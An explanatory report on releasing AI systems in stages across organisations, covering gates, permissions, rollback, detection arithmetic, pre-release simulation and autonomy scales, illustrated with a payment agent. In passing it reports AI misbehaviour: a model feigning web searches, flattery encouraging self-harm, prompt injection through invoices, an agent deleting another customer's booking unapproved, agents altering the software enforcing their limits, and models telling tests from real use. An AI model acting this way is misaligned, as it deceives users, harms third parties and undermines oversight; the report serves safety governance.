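# Graduated deployment of AI systems across organisations with common standards

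## What is graduated deployment, and what must organisations share to do it together?

Graduated deployment means releasing an AI system in stages. Each stage lets more people use the system or lets it do more without a person's approval, and the system moves to the next stage only when it meets conditions written down in advance. One organisation can do this alone if it controls the whole system. It is harder when several organisations each control a part, as happens whenever a business builds on a model that another company trained.

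Suppose a furniture maker wants an AI agent to handle its supplier invoices. For two months, the agent reads each invoice and drafts a payment, which a clerk checks and types into the bank's website. The company then lets the agent submit payments below £500 itself after the clerk approves each one. In the last stage, the agent pays suppliers without anyone's approval and exchanges messages with their billing software when an amount is in dispute.

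| Stage | Who may use it | What it may do | What it connects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Two clerks | Prepare a payment for a clerk to enter | A read-only copy of the invoices |
| Small payments | The finance department | Submit a payment under £500 after a clerk approves | The company's bank account |
| Unaided payments | The finance department | Pay any listed supplier, up to a monthly limit | The bank account and the suppliers' billing systems |

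The set of users hardly changes here, but the last stage carries far more risk than the first, so it helps to consider the table's three columns separately. A developer can stage only who can use a system. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, cite Meta, which gave full access to its language model OPT-175B only to researchers doing noncommercial work. The furniture maker mostly stages what the agent may do. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a framework for companies adopting AI, recommends the same order, in which a company proves its identity and governance controls on assisted use before it extends autonomy. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating business agents, likewise advises most companies to begin with agents that only summarise information or prepare actions for approval.

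Connections are the easiest of the three to overlook. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance binds the agents that interact. One organisation may govern all the agents ("singular" governance), several may deploy them under agreed rules ("federated"), or the agents may meet over public infrastructure with no central authority ("open"). The furniture maker leaves the singular case when its agent first negotiates with a supplier's software, and it could do that without raising any payment limit. The last stage of the example is also slightly badly designed, because it removes the clerk and adds the suppliers' systems at the same time. If payments then go wrong, the company will struggle to tell which change caused the problem. A more careful company would keep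 the clerk while it connected the suppliers.

### The terms

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and first makes it available. The deployer uses the model in its own product or operations, as the furniture maker does. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools to complete a task. Reid and colleagues describe it as working in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model plans, and surrounding software called the harness turns the model's output into actions. The harness can also hold the checkpoint at which a person must approve an action, and whoever controls the harness then controls that checkpoint.

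A stage is a period with a fixed set of users, uses and permissions. A permission allows the system to take an action or use a resource, whether software enforces the limit or only a written rule does. An access tier is a class of users who get the same capabilities and the same safeguards; some developers already vet customers before admitting them to one. A gate is the set of stated conditions for moving to the next stage, together with the party that judges whether they are met. For the furniture maker, the condition might be 1,000 drafts in a row with the right payee and amount, judged by the finance director and not by the team that set up the agent. Rollback returns a system to an earlier version, more limited permissions or a smaller set of users.

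Staged deployment involves several decisions, whereas a one-off approval is a single yes or no, normally based on tests done before anyone uses the system. Barrett and colleagues recommend "go/no-go" decisions at major stages of development and deployment, and each gate is a decision of that sort. The process becomes graduated when later decisions draw on what happened in earlier stages. A firm that opens a product to a tenth of its customers on Monday and to everyone on Friday, whatever happens in between, is following a timetable without gates. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a staged release had gates. Barrett and colleagues note that xAI followed a staged approach with its model Grok-1 before publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), but they did not know what safety testing xAI had done before publishing them.

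A pause stops both development and deployment. Under the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which Barrett and colleagues build on, this should happen when risks are unacceptable and last "until risks can be sufficiently managed". A system that fails a gate only stops advancing, so its current users keep it and continue to produce evidence about it. If that evidence is bad enough, the deployer rolls the system back to an earlier stage, or pauses it fully if no earlier stage is safe.

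### Why one firm's stages are not enough

The furniture maker uses a model that a developer trained and a cloud provider hosts. A software vendor may have built the finished agent, and the results affect the suppliers. At each handover, someone can undo a limit that an earlier party set, often without meaning to.

Suppose the developer tested the model for payments only with a person approving every transfer, and made that approval a condition in its terms of use. The cloud provider passes on the model with a link to the terms. The vendor builds the approval step into the harness, but adds a setting to switch it off because customers asked for one. The furniture maker then switches it off. The condition has lapsed without any security breach, and the developer cannot see this because it does not run the harness. Limits on who may use a model can fail in a similar way. A developer may admit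 only vetted companies, but one of them may build a product that it sells to anybody.

Changes by the developer also cause problems. If the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the furniture maker's 1,000 clean drafts are evidence about a system it no longer uses, and the company may not know that it should go back a stage.

Agents can also affect people outside the chain. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, which advises on cyber security, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request in another organisation's booking system (ASD 2026). The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not reverse it. This single incident does not show how common such cases are. But the customer who lost the place was neither the agent's user nor its deployer, and no stage the user could have set up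 would have protected that customer unless the booking system also enforced a limit.

Where a single party must execute every risky action, a hard limit set by that party is probably worth more than several promises made earlier in the chain. A bank, for example, can refuse any payment over £500, whatever the developer, the vendor and the furniture maker have agreed or forgotten. But when an agent edits files, sends emails or changes other people's bookings, there may be no single party that can block its actions. Even the bank sees only the amount and the payee, so it cannot tell whether a clerk approved the payment or whether the model behind it passed any gate unless somebody passes that information along.

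### What the parties have to hold in common

Barrett and colleagues suggest that each organisation should take on the risk work for which it has substantially better information or capability than the others in the chain. This seems right, because the developer can test the model on its own but only the deployer sees the real invoices. But dividing the work this way succeeds only if each party can use what the others find, which requires them to have five things in common.

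Organisations need to define levels in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will handle more capable models. The same word triggers different actions in different frameworks. In the versions compared, a "High" rating required security controls and safeguards at OpenAI and further review and mitigations at Microsoft, while Meta would not release a model with that rating. A deployer that buys from two developers therefore cannot assume that "High" means the same thing at both. Schemes for rating an agent's autonomy have the same problem.

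Each gate needs evidence that another organisation can check. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a framework for governing agents, sets a minimum for companies: identities with a defined scope, rules that software applies to each action, approval logic, a record of every step, and stored proof for risky actions that change something. A receiving organisation would also want to know which model version, harness and permissions produced the record. It would have to consider what the record leaves out, because a thousand honest invoices reveal little about how the agent would handle a dishonest one. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. An invoice could also carry such instructions, so the gate before unaided payments should include a test with hostile invoices.

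Permissions need to travel with the system, so that the bank's software can check a condition such as "only with a clerk's approval". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes permission frameworks made for AI as "relatively nascent". It proposes finding out how much existing methods can do, including extensions of OAuth, the standard that lets one online service act on a user's account at another. It also notes that checking whether a permission is still valid before each action takes time. The delay matters when one piece of software calls another in an automated exchange, but agents usually work on longer timescales and can better tolerate it. For payments, *ContextNest* (2026), a paper on governing the information agents rely on, lists Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay among the relevant standards. Software will not carry every condition,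 because some obligations remain organisational or legal, as *Beyond Task Success* acknowledges.

The fourth thing organisations must share is incident reports. If the furniture maker's agent pays a fraudster, every other company that runs the same agent would want to know before it opens its own next stage. Bengio and colleagues find that information sharing between developers, deployers and infrastructure providers is fragmented, which makes it hard to tell which risks are most likely or would do most harm. The EU's AI Act and a California law now require some sharing of information about risks. Barrett and colleagues recommend that organisations also track near misses, including those on other organisations' systems. In a staged release, near misses probably provide warning with less harm than incidents do, since a near miss at an early stage does little damage.

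Finally, the parties need a way to withdraw a system. ASD (2026), in advice on using agents for cyber defence, lists mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent among the controls that an organisation may need. Across a chain, the developer's decision to withdraw a version must reach the cloud provider and every deployer, and each of them needs a fallback, even if it is only a clerk typing payments into the bank's website again. Barrett and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot decommission the systems that others build with them. They therefore treat publication as a final step for models near the frontier, to follow a closed release in which no substantial harm has emerged. Halting an agent also does not undo what it has already done. The furniture maker can return its agent to drafting within minutes, but it must still try to recover the money from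 the bank or the fraudster.

### Where current guidance stands

Bengio and colleagues, advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, list staged release to limited groups of users among the ways to reduce risk. They describe the practice without recommending it, and say there is limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world. They also report that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable, which means developers both set the gates described above and judge whether they have been met.

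The Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues goes further and tells developers to plan for "gradual, phased releases". It is voluntary, and it says the closed stage before publication of weights should last "a sufficient time period", which leaves the length largely to the developer. It also left agents to a later version, and Berkeley published a separate profile for them in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the new profile holds that model-centred approaches cannot adequately address the risks of agents. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) objects that the profile rests on that same model-centred architecture, and that its controls assume the problem they are meant to address does not arise. The objection matters for staging because a permission or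 a halt mechanism gives little protection if the agent can alter the software that enforces it.

Governments have been most definite about what agents may do. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). They advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, keep them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges (ASD, 2026). They also want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted by TinyFish, a start-up that sells AI web agents.

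Most of this advice is for a single organisation dealing with its own systems. Reid and colleagues deal more directly with agents that cross from one organisation to another. They identify who could act on each risk, and find that no existing party could act on some of them.

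## How can releasing in stages reduce risk, and what can a stage reveal?

Releasing a system in stages can reduce risk by limiting how many people encounter a fault before anyone knows about it, letting the developer learn from early use before expanding access, and giving other people time to prepare. A single staged release can do all three, but each benefit depends on different conditions.

Limiting exposure helps even if nobody studies the early users closely, as long as harm grows with use, somebody eventually notices it, and the developer can then stop it. An email assistant that garbles one message in a million meets these conditions. Limiting exposure doesn't help with a stolen copy of a model, because the thief's use doesn't depend on how many customers the developer has admitted.

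Learning from a stage reduces risk only if the early users and their tasks resemble the later ones, the harm appears while the stage lasts, and whoever decides on wider release is willing to hold the system back. Early access can also give others time to prepare, which doesn't require any of these conditions. For example, a software company could spend a month of early access repairing its products even if the developer learned nothing in that month. But the company has to use the time, and attackers must not get an equivalent capability in the meantime.

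### How much harm a small stage prevents

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a small stage is worth. Suppose people would use a system N times a day at full release, and each use has a probability q of causing harm. The developer allows only a fraction f of that use. It notices the fault after k harmful events, then takes d days to fix or withdraw the system. Harmful events arrive at an average of qfN a day, so the developer waits k/(qfN) days on average before noticing, and another qfNd events occur while it reacts. This gives:

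- expected harm = k + qfNd
- expected time until the fix = k/(qfN) + d days

Suppose an AI system would be used 10 million times a day at full release and causes one harm per million uses. The developer notices the problem after three harms and then needs five days to fix it. At full release, it should expect about 53 harms before the fix. If it first releases the system to 1% of that use, it should expect about 3.5, but the fix would come after about 35 days instead of about five.

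| Share of full use | Expected harms before the fix | Expected days until the fix | Chance of three events within 14 days | Expected harms if everyone gets the system after 14 days, unless the developer has noticed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53 | 5.3 | Almost 100% | 53 |
| 10% | 8 | 8 | Over 99.9% | 8 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 11 | 97% | 7 |
| 1% | 3.5 | 35 | 17% | 45 |

The first three harms occur whatever the size of the stage, so a small stage prevents harm only during the five days it takes to react. A developer that could withdraw the system within an hour would expect about 3.4 harms even at full release, so it would gain almost nothing from staging against a fault of this kind.

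The last column shows what happens when the stage has a fixed end date. A 1% stage produces an average of 1.4 harmful events in 14 days, so it has only about a 17% chance of producing three. If the developer then releases the system to everyone on schedule, it should expect about 45 harms, not much better than with no stage. The 5% stage exposes five times as many people but does far better, because it nearly always catches the fault in time. A very small stage is therefore cautious only if it can last a long time.

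When several organisations take part, they are more likely to detect a problem early if they pool their reports. Suppose ten deployers each run a tenth of the 5% stage. With pooled reports, they have the 97% chance shown in the table of noticing the problem within 14 days. If each waits until it has seen three events itself, the chance that any of them notices in that time falls to about 29%. Underreporting also delays detection. If users report one harm in ten, three reports correspond to about 30 harms, and at the 1% stage the fix arrives after roughly 305 days.

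### What a clean record is worth

Many stages end without a known failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n such uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

A 14-day stage at 1% covers 1.4 million uses. Even if all of them are clean, the failure rate could still be about 2.1 per million, which would mean 21 harms a day at full release. The fault in the example, at one per million, has about a 25% chance of never occurring during that stage. The furniture maker's 1,000 correct drafts are weaker evidence. The rate of wrong payments could still be three per thousand, and a company with 500 invoices a month could then expect one or two a month.

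A developer can collect some evidence before any users are exposed to a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and replaced the last reply with one written by the unreleased model. They used how often the new replies showed misbehaviour to forecast the rate after release. Across three releases, most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the rate OpenAI later measured in real use.

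The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. The behaviour had first appeared with GPT-5.1.

Simulations are also unlikely to reveal very rare faults. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, or 30 times the rate in the example above. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

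Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Differences between old and new conversations mattered less. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is a fairly good argument for a live stage, where the model works with real tools and files. For agents, the alternative is to have another model imitate the tools, which can be convincing. In tests on coding work inside OpenAI, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. But the team had the code as it stood at the time of each task and a record of past tool responses. A deployer that had to imitate five suppliers' billing systems would have much less to work from.

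Another advantage of real use over ordinary tests is that the model is less likely to mistake it for a test. In the same study, GPT-5.2, used as a detector, classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated deployment was much closer to that for real use, so simulation keeps most of this advantage without exposing anyone to the model.

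It therefore seems sensible to use simulation to find frequent faults and to reserve live stages for rarer faults and for work with real tools. But neither method provides much evidence about how the model would behave with permissions it did not have at the time. Williams and colleagues caution against applying their results to step changes in what a model can do.

### When early use is a poor guide

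The calculations so far assume that q is the same for early and later users. If the developer admits only vetted customers, q for misuse will probably differ between the two groups. A million uses without incident by hospital security teams may show that the system rarely breaks their software, but they are almost no evidence of what a criminal would do with it. The 3/n bound applies only to people like those who took part.

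A random sample of the public would be more representative. Engineers often release software updates in a similar way, sending them to a small share of machines first. But limiting access to 1% of the public would not cut misuse to 1%, because an attacker who gets in can use the system thousands of times and sell the results. Attackers also have more reason than most people to open several accounts, which raises their chance of being selected.

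The developer may even want to see some misuse. A developer might let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) through an online service before publishing its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a developer will typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse before the weights are public. Vetting early users protects the public better but reveals less about misuse, so a developer that relies on vetting needs separate evidence before it opens the system to everyone, for example from testers paid to attack the safeguards.

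Failures can also cluster. The 3/n bound treats each use as an independent trial, but copies of a model share the same weaknesses, and users of one product often give it nearly the same task. Suppose 200 companies record 1.4 million uses without a failure, and failures depend mainly on how each company has set up the system. The evidence is then closer to 200 trials than to 1.4 million, and the upper bound is 3/200, or 1.5% of companies. A newly published way around the safeguards would be worse, because every copy might fail at about the same time after months without trouble.

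Changes over time are also useful evidence. Williams and colleagues found that for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. They note that updates to the model's standing instructions may partly explain this. Still, a low rate during two weeks in August may not predict the rate at the start of the school year.

### Harms that appear late or cannot be undone

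Even a stage with very few people can fail if they all enter at once. On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, a drug intended to modulate the immune system, in its first human trial. All six had multiorgan failure and almost died, as Day reported in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (2006). Two other volunteers received a placebo and had no such reaction, according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*, and the regulator suspended the trial. The Royal Statistical Society's report, RSS (2007), found that some of the six suffered long-term consequences.

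Six people is a tiny first stage for a drug that might eventually have reached thousands. But all six received it before anyone could act on the first reaction, so the trial was as small as a staged release but gave no chance to stop between exposures. The official inquiry, under Gordon Duff, recommended that trials of this type give the first dose to one person, then wait long enough for any reaction to develop before giving the drug to anyone else, as CORDIS reported in *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*.

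The inquiry also shows that tests before release can miss a danger. Animal tests had not produced similar reactions. Investigators later recreated the drug's effect in the laboratory, according to Science|Business in *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*. A laboratory test could therefore have revealed the effect, but nobody had run it before the volunteers fell ill. Dosing people one at a time would have limited the harm without anyone having to think of the right test first.

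If each harm becomes visible L days after the use that caused it, the expected total in the earlier arithmetic becomes k + qfN(L + d). With a 30-day delay, full release leads to about 353 harms and a 1% stage to about 6.5, so staging becomes more valuable. But a 14-day stage would end before the first harm was visible, however many people took part. For example, the furniture maker's agent might pay a fraudster who has supplied false bank details, and the company might only find out when the real supplier asks for its money a month later. The stage needs to last longer than that month and, if possible, the first few payments should be made well before the rest.

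Some harms are so severe that even one is unacceptable. The formula is of little help for these, because it always includes the k events that people suffer before the developer notices. A gate against such harms has to rely on tests, limits that make the action impossible, or near misses.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot reduce f again. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because the weights were public and were downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A developer can still release weights in steps. OpenAI published GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest. Each step was permanent, but the early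 ones released less capable models.

Casper and colleagues also look at technical halfway points, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's server or tying it to secure hardware, but they are doubtful about most of them. Running encrypted models, for instance, is currently practical only with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. They also checked the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models and several image and video generators, and found no mention of staged deployment. Some developers may have staged their releases without reporting it.

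### Time for others to prepare

The case for giving others time is clearest in cyber security, because the same model can help people repair software and break into it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a race. A defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which protects users only as they install it. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the patch once it is released. In each round of the race, each side's chance of completing its next step depends on the AI model it has.

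An illustrative example shows why the order of release matters. Suppose each uncertain step succeeds half the time, and shipping a finished patch always takes one round. The defender needs seven rounds on average and the attacker needs four. If both get a better model that succeeds 90% of the time, the defender needs about 4.3 rounds and the attacker about 2.2, so the attacker still finishes first. If only the defender gets the better model, it needs about 4.3 rounds against the attacker's four, but a one-round head start would put it ahead.

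In the full game, Landolt and colleagues let both sides choose their moves and the developer choose when to release. They find that defenders do better when they get access before everyone else than when the developer releases to everyone at once or to nobody. Giving defenders early access also gives the developer its highest payoff, after subtracting what it loses by delaying the public release. They cite Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

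The conclusion depends heavily on attackers staying a generation behind. A rival's model, a stolen password or a careless vetted customer could end the head start early. Landolt and colleagues also used success rates estimated by a panel of language models, so their results support the order of release better than any particular length of head start. Defenders must also be able to install patches during the early access period, and a hospital that takes six months to update its machines gains little from a one-month head start.

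### Should society learn before it adopts?

Economists have studied a larger version of the same problem. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) considers a technology that raises growth but might cause a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will ever come, and each year without one makes it seem less likely. If it does come, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot go back. The paper finds that sectors should adopt gradually, starting with those where the damage would be smallest, and that adoption should speed up later. The journal version (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes this accelerating path as typical, so it is not a universal rule.

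In Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example, society initially believes there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology would be unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, that estimate falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points. The more productive technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its capability, while a few years' delay sacrifices little compared with the long-run gain. These timescales deserve little weight because they depend on inputs that Acemoglu and Lensman chose for illustration and whose true values they call hugely uncertain.

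They also assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may discover some harms only by using AI. In his model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of society that has adopted it.

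Adopting AI everywhere at once can be the best choice if doing so reveals whether it is harmful and society can then abandon it. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, with a 30% chance of causing damage of 4. The first period then has an expected loss of 0.2. But in the 70% of cases where AI proves harmless, society keeps using it and gains another 1 in the next period. If gains in that period count for 0.9 as much as gains today, this adds an expected 0.63, for a total expected gain of 0.43.

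Taken literally, that is an argument against stages, because a 1% stage would have only a 1% chance of revealing the harm. This is much too pessimistic for a fault like the one in the earlier example. With 10 million uses a day, a 5% stage almost always reveals the fault within two weeks, and releasing to the other 95% would add very little information. Gans is more convincing about effects that depend on how people respond to each other. His example is students, who might lose motivation when AI makes assessment harder but might later find new ways to learn. Neither a laboratory nor a trial in two schools would show how a whole education system adapts.

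Gans also favours some caution when adoption is irreversible. In that case, someone who would otherwise adopt fully should hold back a little to learn first, while someone who would otherwise refuse may do better to adopt a little. Both end up with something like a first stage. Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly over whether people can learn enough just by waiting, and the answer probably differs by harm. Researchers can look for dangerous chemical knowledge without releasing a model, but they would find it much harder to learn in a laboratory how millions of people come to depend on a companion chatbot.

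*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It considers a regulator who does not know what a company has learned, or how far the company's interests differ from society's. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is a cap on how much the company may scale up in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives. If the company scales up more slowly than the cap allows because it has private bad news, society benefits too. The same result holds when waiting also gives people time to reduce the harm.

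This comes closer to graduated deployment than a single pause does, but it doesn't help choose the limit, and the regulator needs to see the evidence that each expansion produces. Someone also has to enforce the limit. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy the paper proposes is a regulatory sandbox, which keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets the other sectors choose freely whether to adopt it.

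### Is staging necessary if other safeguards work?

One can reasonably argue that staging is unnecessary. If tests find the dangerous capabilities before release, filters block misuse, and monitoring catches the remaining cases within minutes, q is tiny and d is short, so a stage would prevent almost nothing. A stage also adds little when a new model is barely more capable than those already available to everyone. In related work on learning by doing, Gans concludes that the better society can limit the damage from AI, the less it gains from adopting AI rapidly in order to learn.

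It is difficult to know whether the safeguards work. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, even though OpenAI already knew about the behaviour and had a method for measuring it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) recommends several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. Limiting the number of users is a useful layer because it can contain a failure that nobody understands yet. The argument for leaving out this limit is strongest for small updates that can be rolled back quickly, and weakest for large jumps in capability or harms that take months to appear.

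A restricted stage still needs other safeguards, some of which keep it restricted. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the expected harm from different ways of releasing models with strong cyber capabilities. For the most advanced models in June 2026, the estimates for public access were above the proposed limit, even with strong safeguards, and only use inside the developer was clearly below it. Access for trusted customers could be acceptable if independent audits confirmed the identity checks, the monitoring and the protection against hijacked accounts. The figures rest on assumed scenarios, and the paper calls for replacing them with historical and audited data. Whatever the figures, a 1% stage stays at 1% only while nobody else can use the vetted customers' access.

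## How are levels of autonomy for AI agents defined?

An autonomy level describes how much an agent may do before a person must approve or take over. Several organisations have published numbered scales, which let a company state its agent's level without listing every permission. But the scales measure different things, so a furniture maker's payment agent, for example, can get different numbers on different scales.

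Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role the user keeps. Here is how each could work for invoices:

| Level | User's role | Control the agent must offer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent acts only on request or after approval | A clerk opens an invoice and asks the agent to fill in the payee and amount |
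| 2 | Collaborator | Each can hand work to the other, and both can see progress | The agent handles routine invoices and the clerk handles odd ones, but the clerk can edit or take over anything |
| 3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback as well as approval | The agent plans the month's payments and asks the finance director which suppliers matter most |
| 4 | Approver | The agent seeks approval for consequential actions, under conditions the user can set | The agent chooses what to pay and when, and a clerk answers yes or no |
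| 5 | Observer | The user has an emergency off switch | The agent pays everyone, and the clerk can read the log or shut it down |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. In the paper's example of an agent that writes a research report, the level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while the level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks the user to confirm it. At level 5, the user cannot correct the agent except by switching it off. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with a possible exception for closed environments, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

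Their main claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that its capability does not determine it. All five versions of their report-writing agent have the same model, tools and computer. A very capable agent can consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run alone on a simple task. If this is right, a company does not need to give its agent more autonomy when it installs a better model.

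Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act on an intention. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The five levels measure only autonomy, so they are not meant to show how much damage an agent could do.

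### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates". Each would give the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body would then run its own tests. The published version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that the outside body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company.

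The certificate would lapse if the agent's specifications or environment changed, and the developer would have to renew it. So if a developer replaced the furniture maker's model, the company or a supplier could look up the certificate and see that it no longer applied.

The proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", is less convincing. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches the required score on all of them. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more help, until the agent succeeds. The agent's level reflects the least help it needed.

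Suppose a payment agent has no approval step and often gets the amount wrong. It would fail the test alone but might pass with a clerk's advice. It would then be rated level 3, even though it can pay suppliers without approval. The test measures how much help the agent needs to do well, which depends heavily on its capability. A certificate that sets a maximum level of autonomy should instead depend on what the agent can do when the clerk refuses or does not answer. Feng and colleagues only sketch the procedure, and a certifying body could add this check.

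A certificate would also need to cover the harness, because the vendor in the earlier example included a setting that switches off approval. The "user" in this scheme can be another AI system. If a scheduling agent approved every payment, the payment agent could keep its level 4 certificate with no clerk involved. A bank that wants a human to approve payments would have to require that separately.

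### Scales for vehicles and security teams

The best-known autonomy scale is J3016, which the engineering body SAE International wrote for road vehicles. It divides the work of driving between the person and the machine:

- At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency.
- At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, while the driver does the rest and watches the road.
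- At Level 2 the car controls both, but the driver must still watch the road throughout.
- At Level 3 the car drives and watches the road, and a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
- At Level 4 the car needs nobody to take over, because it can bring itself to a safe stop.
- At Level 5 it can do this anywhere, and in any conditions, that a human driver could manage.

Below Level 5, each automated feature has an "operational design domain", the conditions in which its manufacturer designed it to work. These might be mapped city streets below a certain speed, or motorways in dry weather. A car that is at Level 4 in those conditions can need a driver elsewhere. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, so two Level 4 cars may have very different crash rates. Regulators need evidence beyond the level before they grant permits for driverless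 cars.

Security teams have their own scales. Amazon Web Services, which hosts agents for other companies, published the four-level Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix in 2025. A Scope 1 agent can read information but cannot change anything. A Scope 2 agent can make changes if a person approves each one. In Scope 3, a person starts the task and the agent completes it without further approval. A Scope 4 agent starts tasks itself, for example when an email arrives. The distinction between Scopes 3 and 4 is useful for security because an outsider who can send that email can start the agent.

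### A profile instead of a number

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) describes an agent with a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile instead of a single number. The profile separates autonomy, meaning how much the agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal, from authority, meaning what it may read, change, send or spend. A company writes a profile for each use of an agent, so the same software can have one profile in accounts and another in customer service.

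The profile sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. Its register of consequential events records whether each action is reversible, who must approve it and where to escalate a problem. The company sets "promotion gates" in advance and may widen the agent's authority only with new evidence and sign-offs. This is nearly the full set of stages and gates that graduated deployment needs, at least inside one company.

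The scheme uses numbers only to describe where the agent operates. Tier 1 is a single organisation, tier 2 is one platform with common rules, and tier 3 spans several platforms, much like the three kinds of governance that Reid and colleagues describe. The World Economic Forum warns that agents can break the rules when they interact even if each complies with its own certificate, which is a limit of certifying agents one at a time.

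### The payment agent under four schemes

The table below classifies the furniture maker's three stages, plus the more careful version in which the company connects the suppliers' systems but a clerk still approves every payment and message. J3016 covers only vehicles, so its column is an analogy.

| Version of the agent | Feng and colleagues | SAE J3016 | Amazon's matrix | World Economic Forum |
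|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts payments for a clerk to enter | Level 1, or 2 if it works through the pile alone | Level 0 | Scope 1 | Tier 1; payment prohibited |
| Submits payments under £500 after approval | Level 4 | Level 2 | Scope 2 | Tier 1; payment conditional |
| The same, with suppliers' systems connected | Level 4 | Level 2 | Scope 2 | Tier 3; payment and messages conditional |
| Pays listed suppliers unaided, up to a monthly limit | Level 5, or 4 if it asks a clerk about anything over the limit | Level 4, or 3 if a clerk must be ready to take over | Scope 4 if an invoice sets it off, or 3 if a clerk starts each run | Tier 3; payment permitted up to the limit |

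"Level 4" means that a person still approves important actions in one scheme, but that the agent can operate without human involvement in another. A supplier that agreed to deal only with agents "up to level 4" could therefore end up dealing with either kind. "High" risk ratings also mean different things from one developer to another.

Connecting the suppliers exposes the agent to software that the furniture maker does not control, but the first three columns stay the same and only the World Economic Forum's tiers reflect the change.

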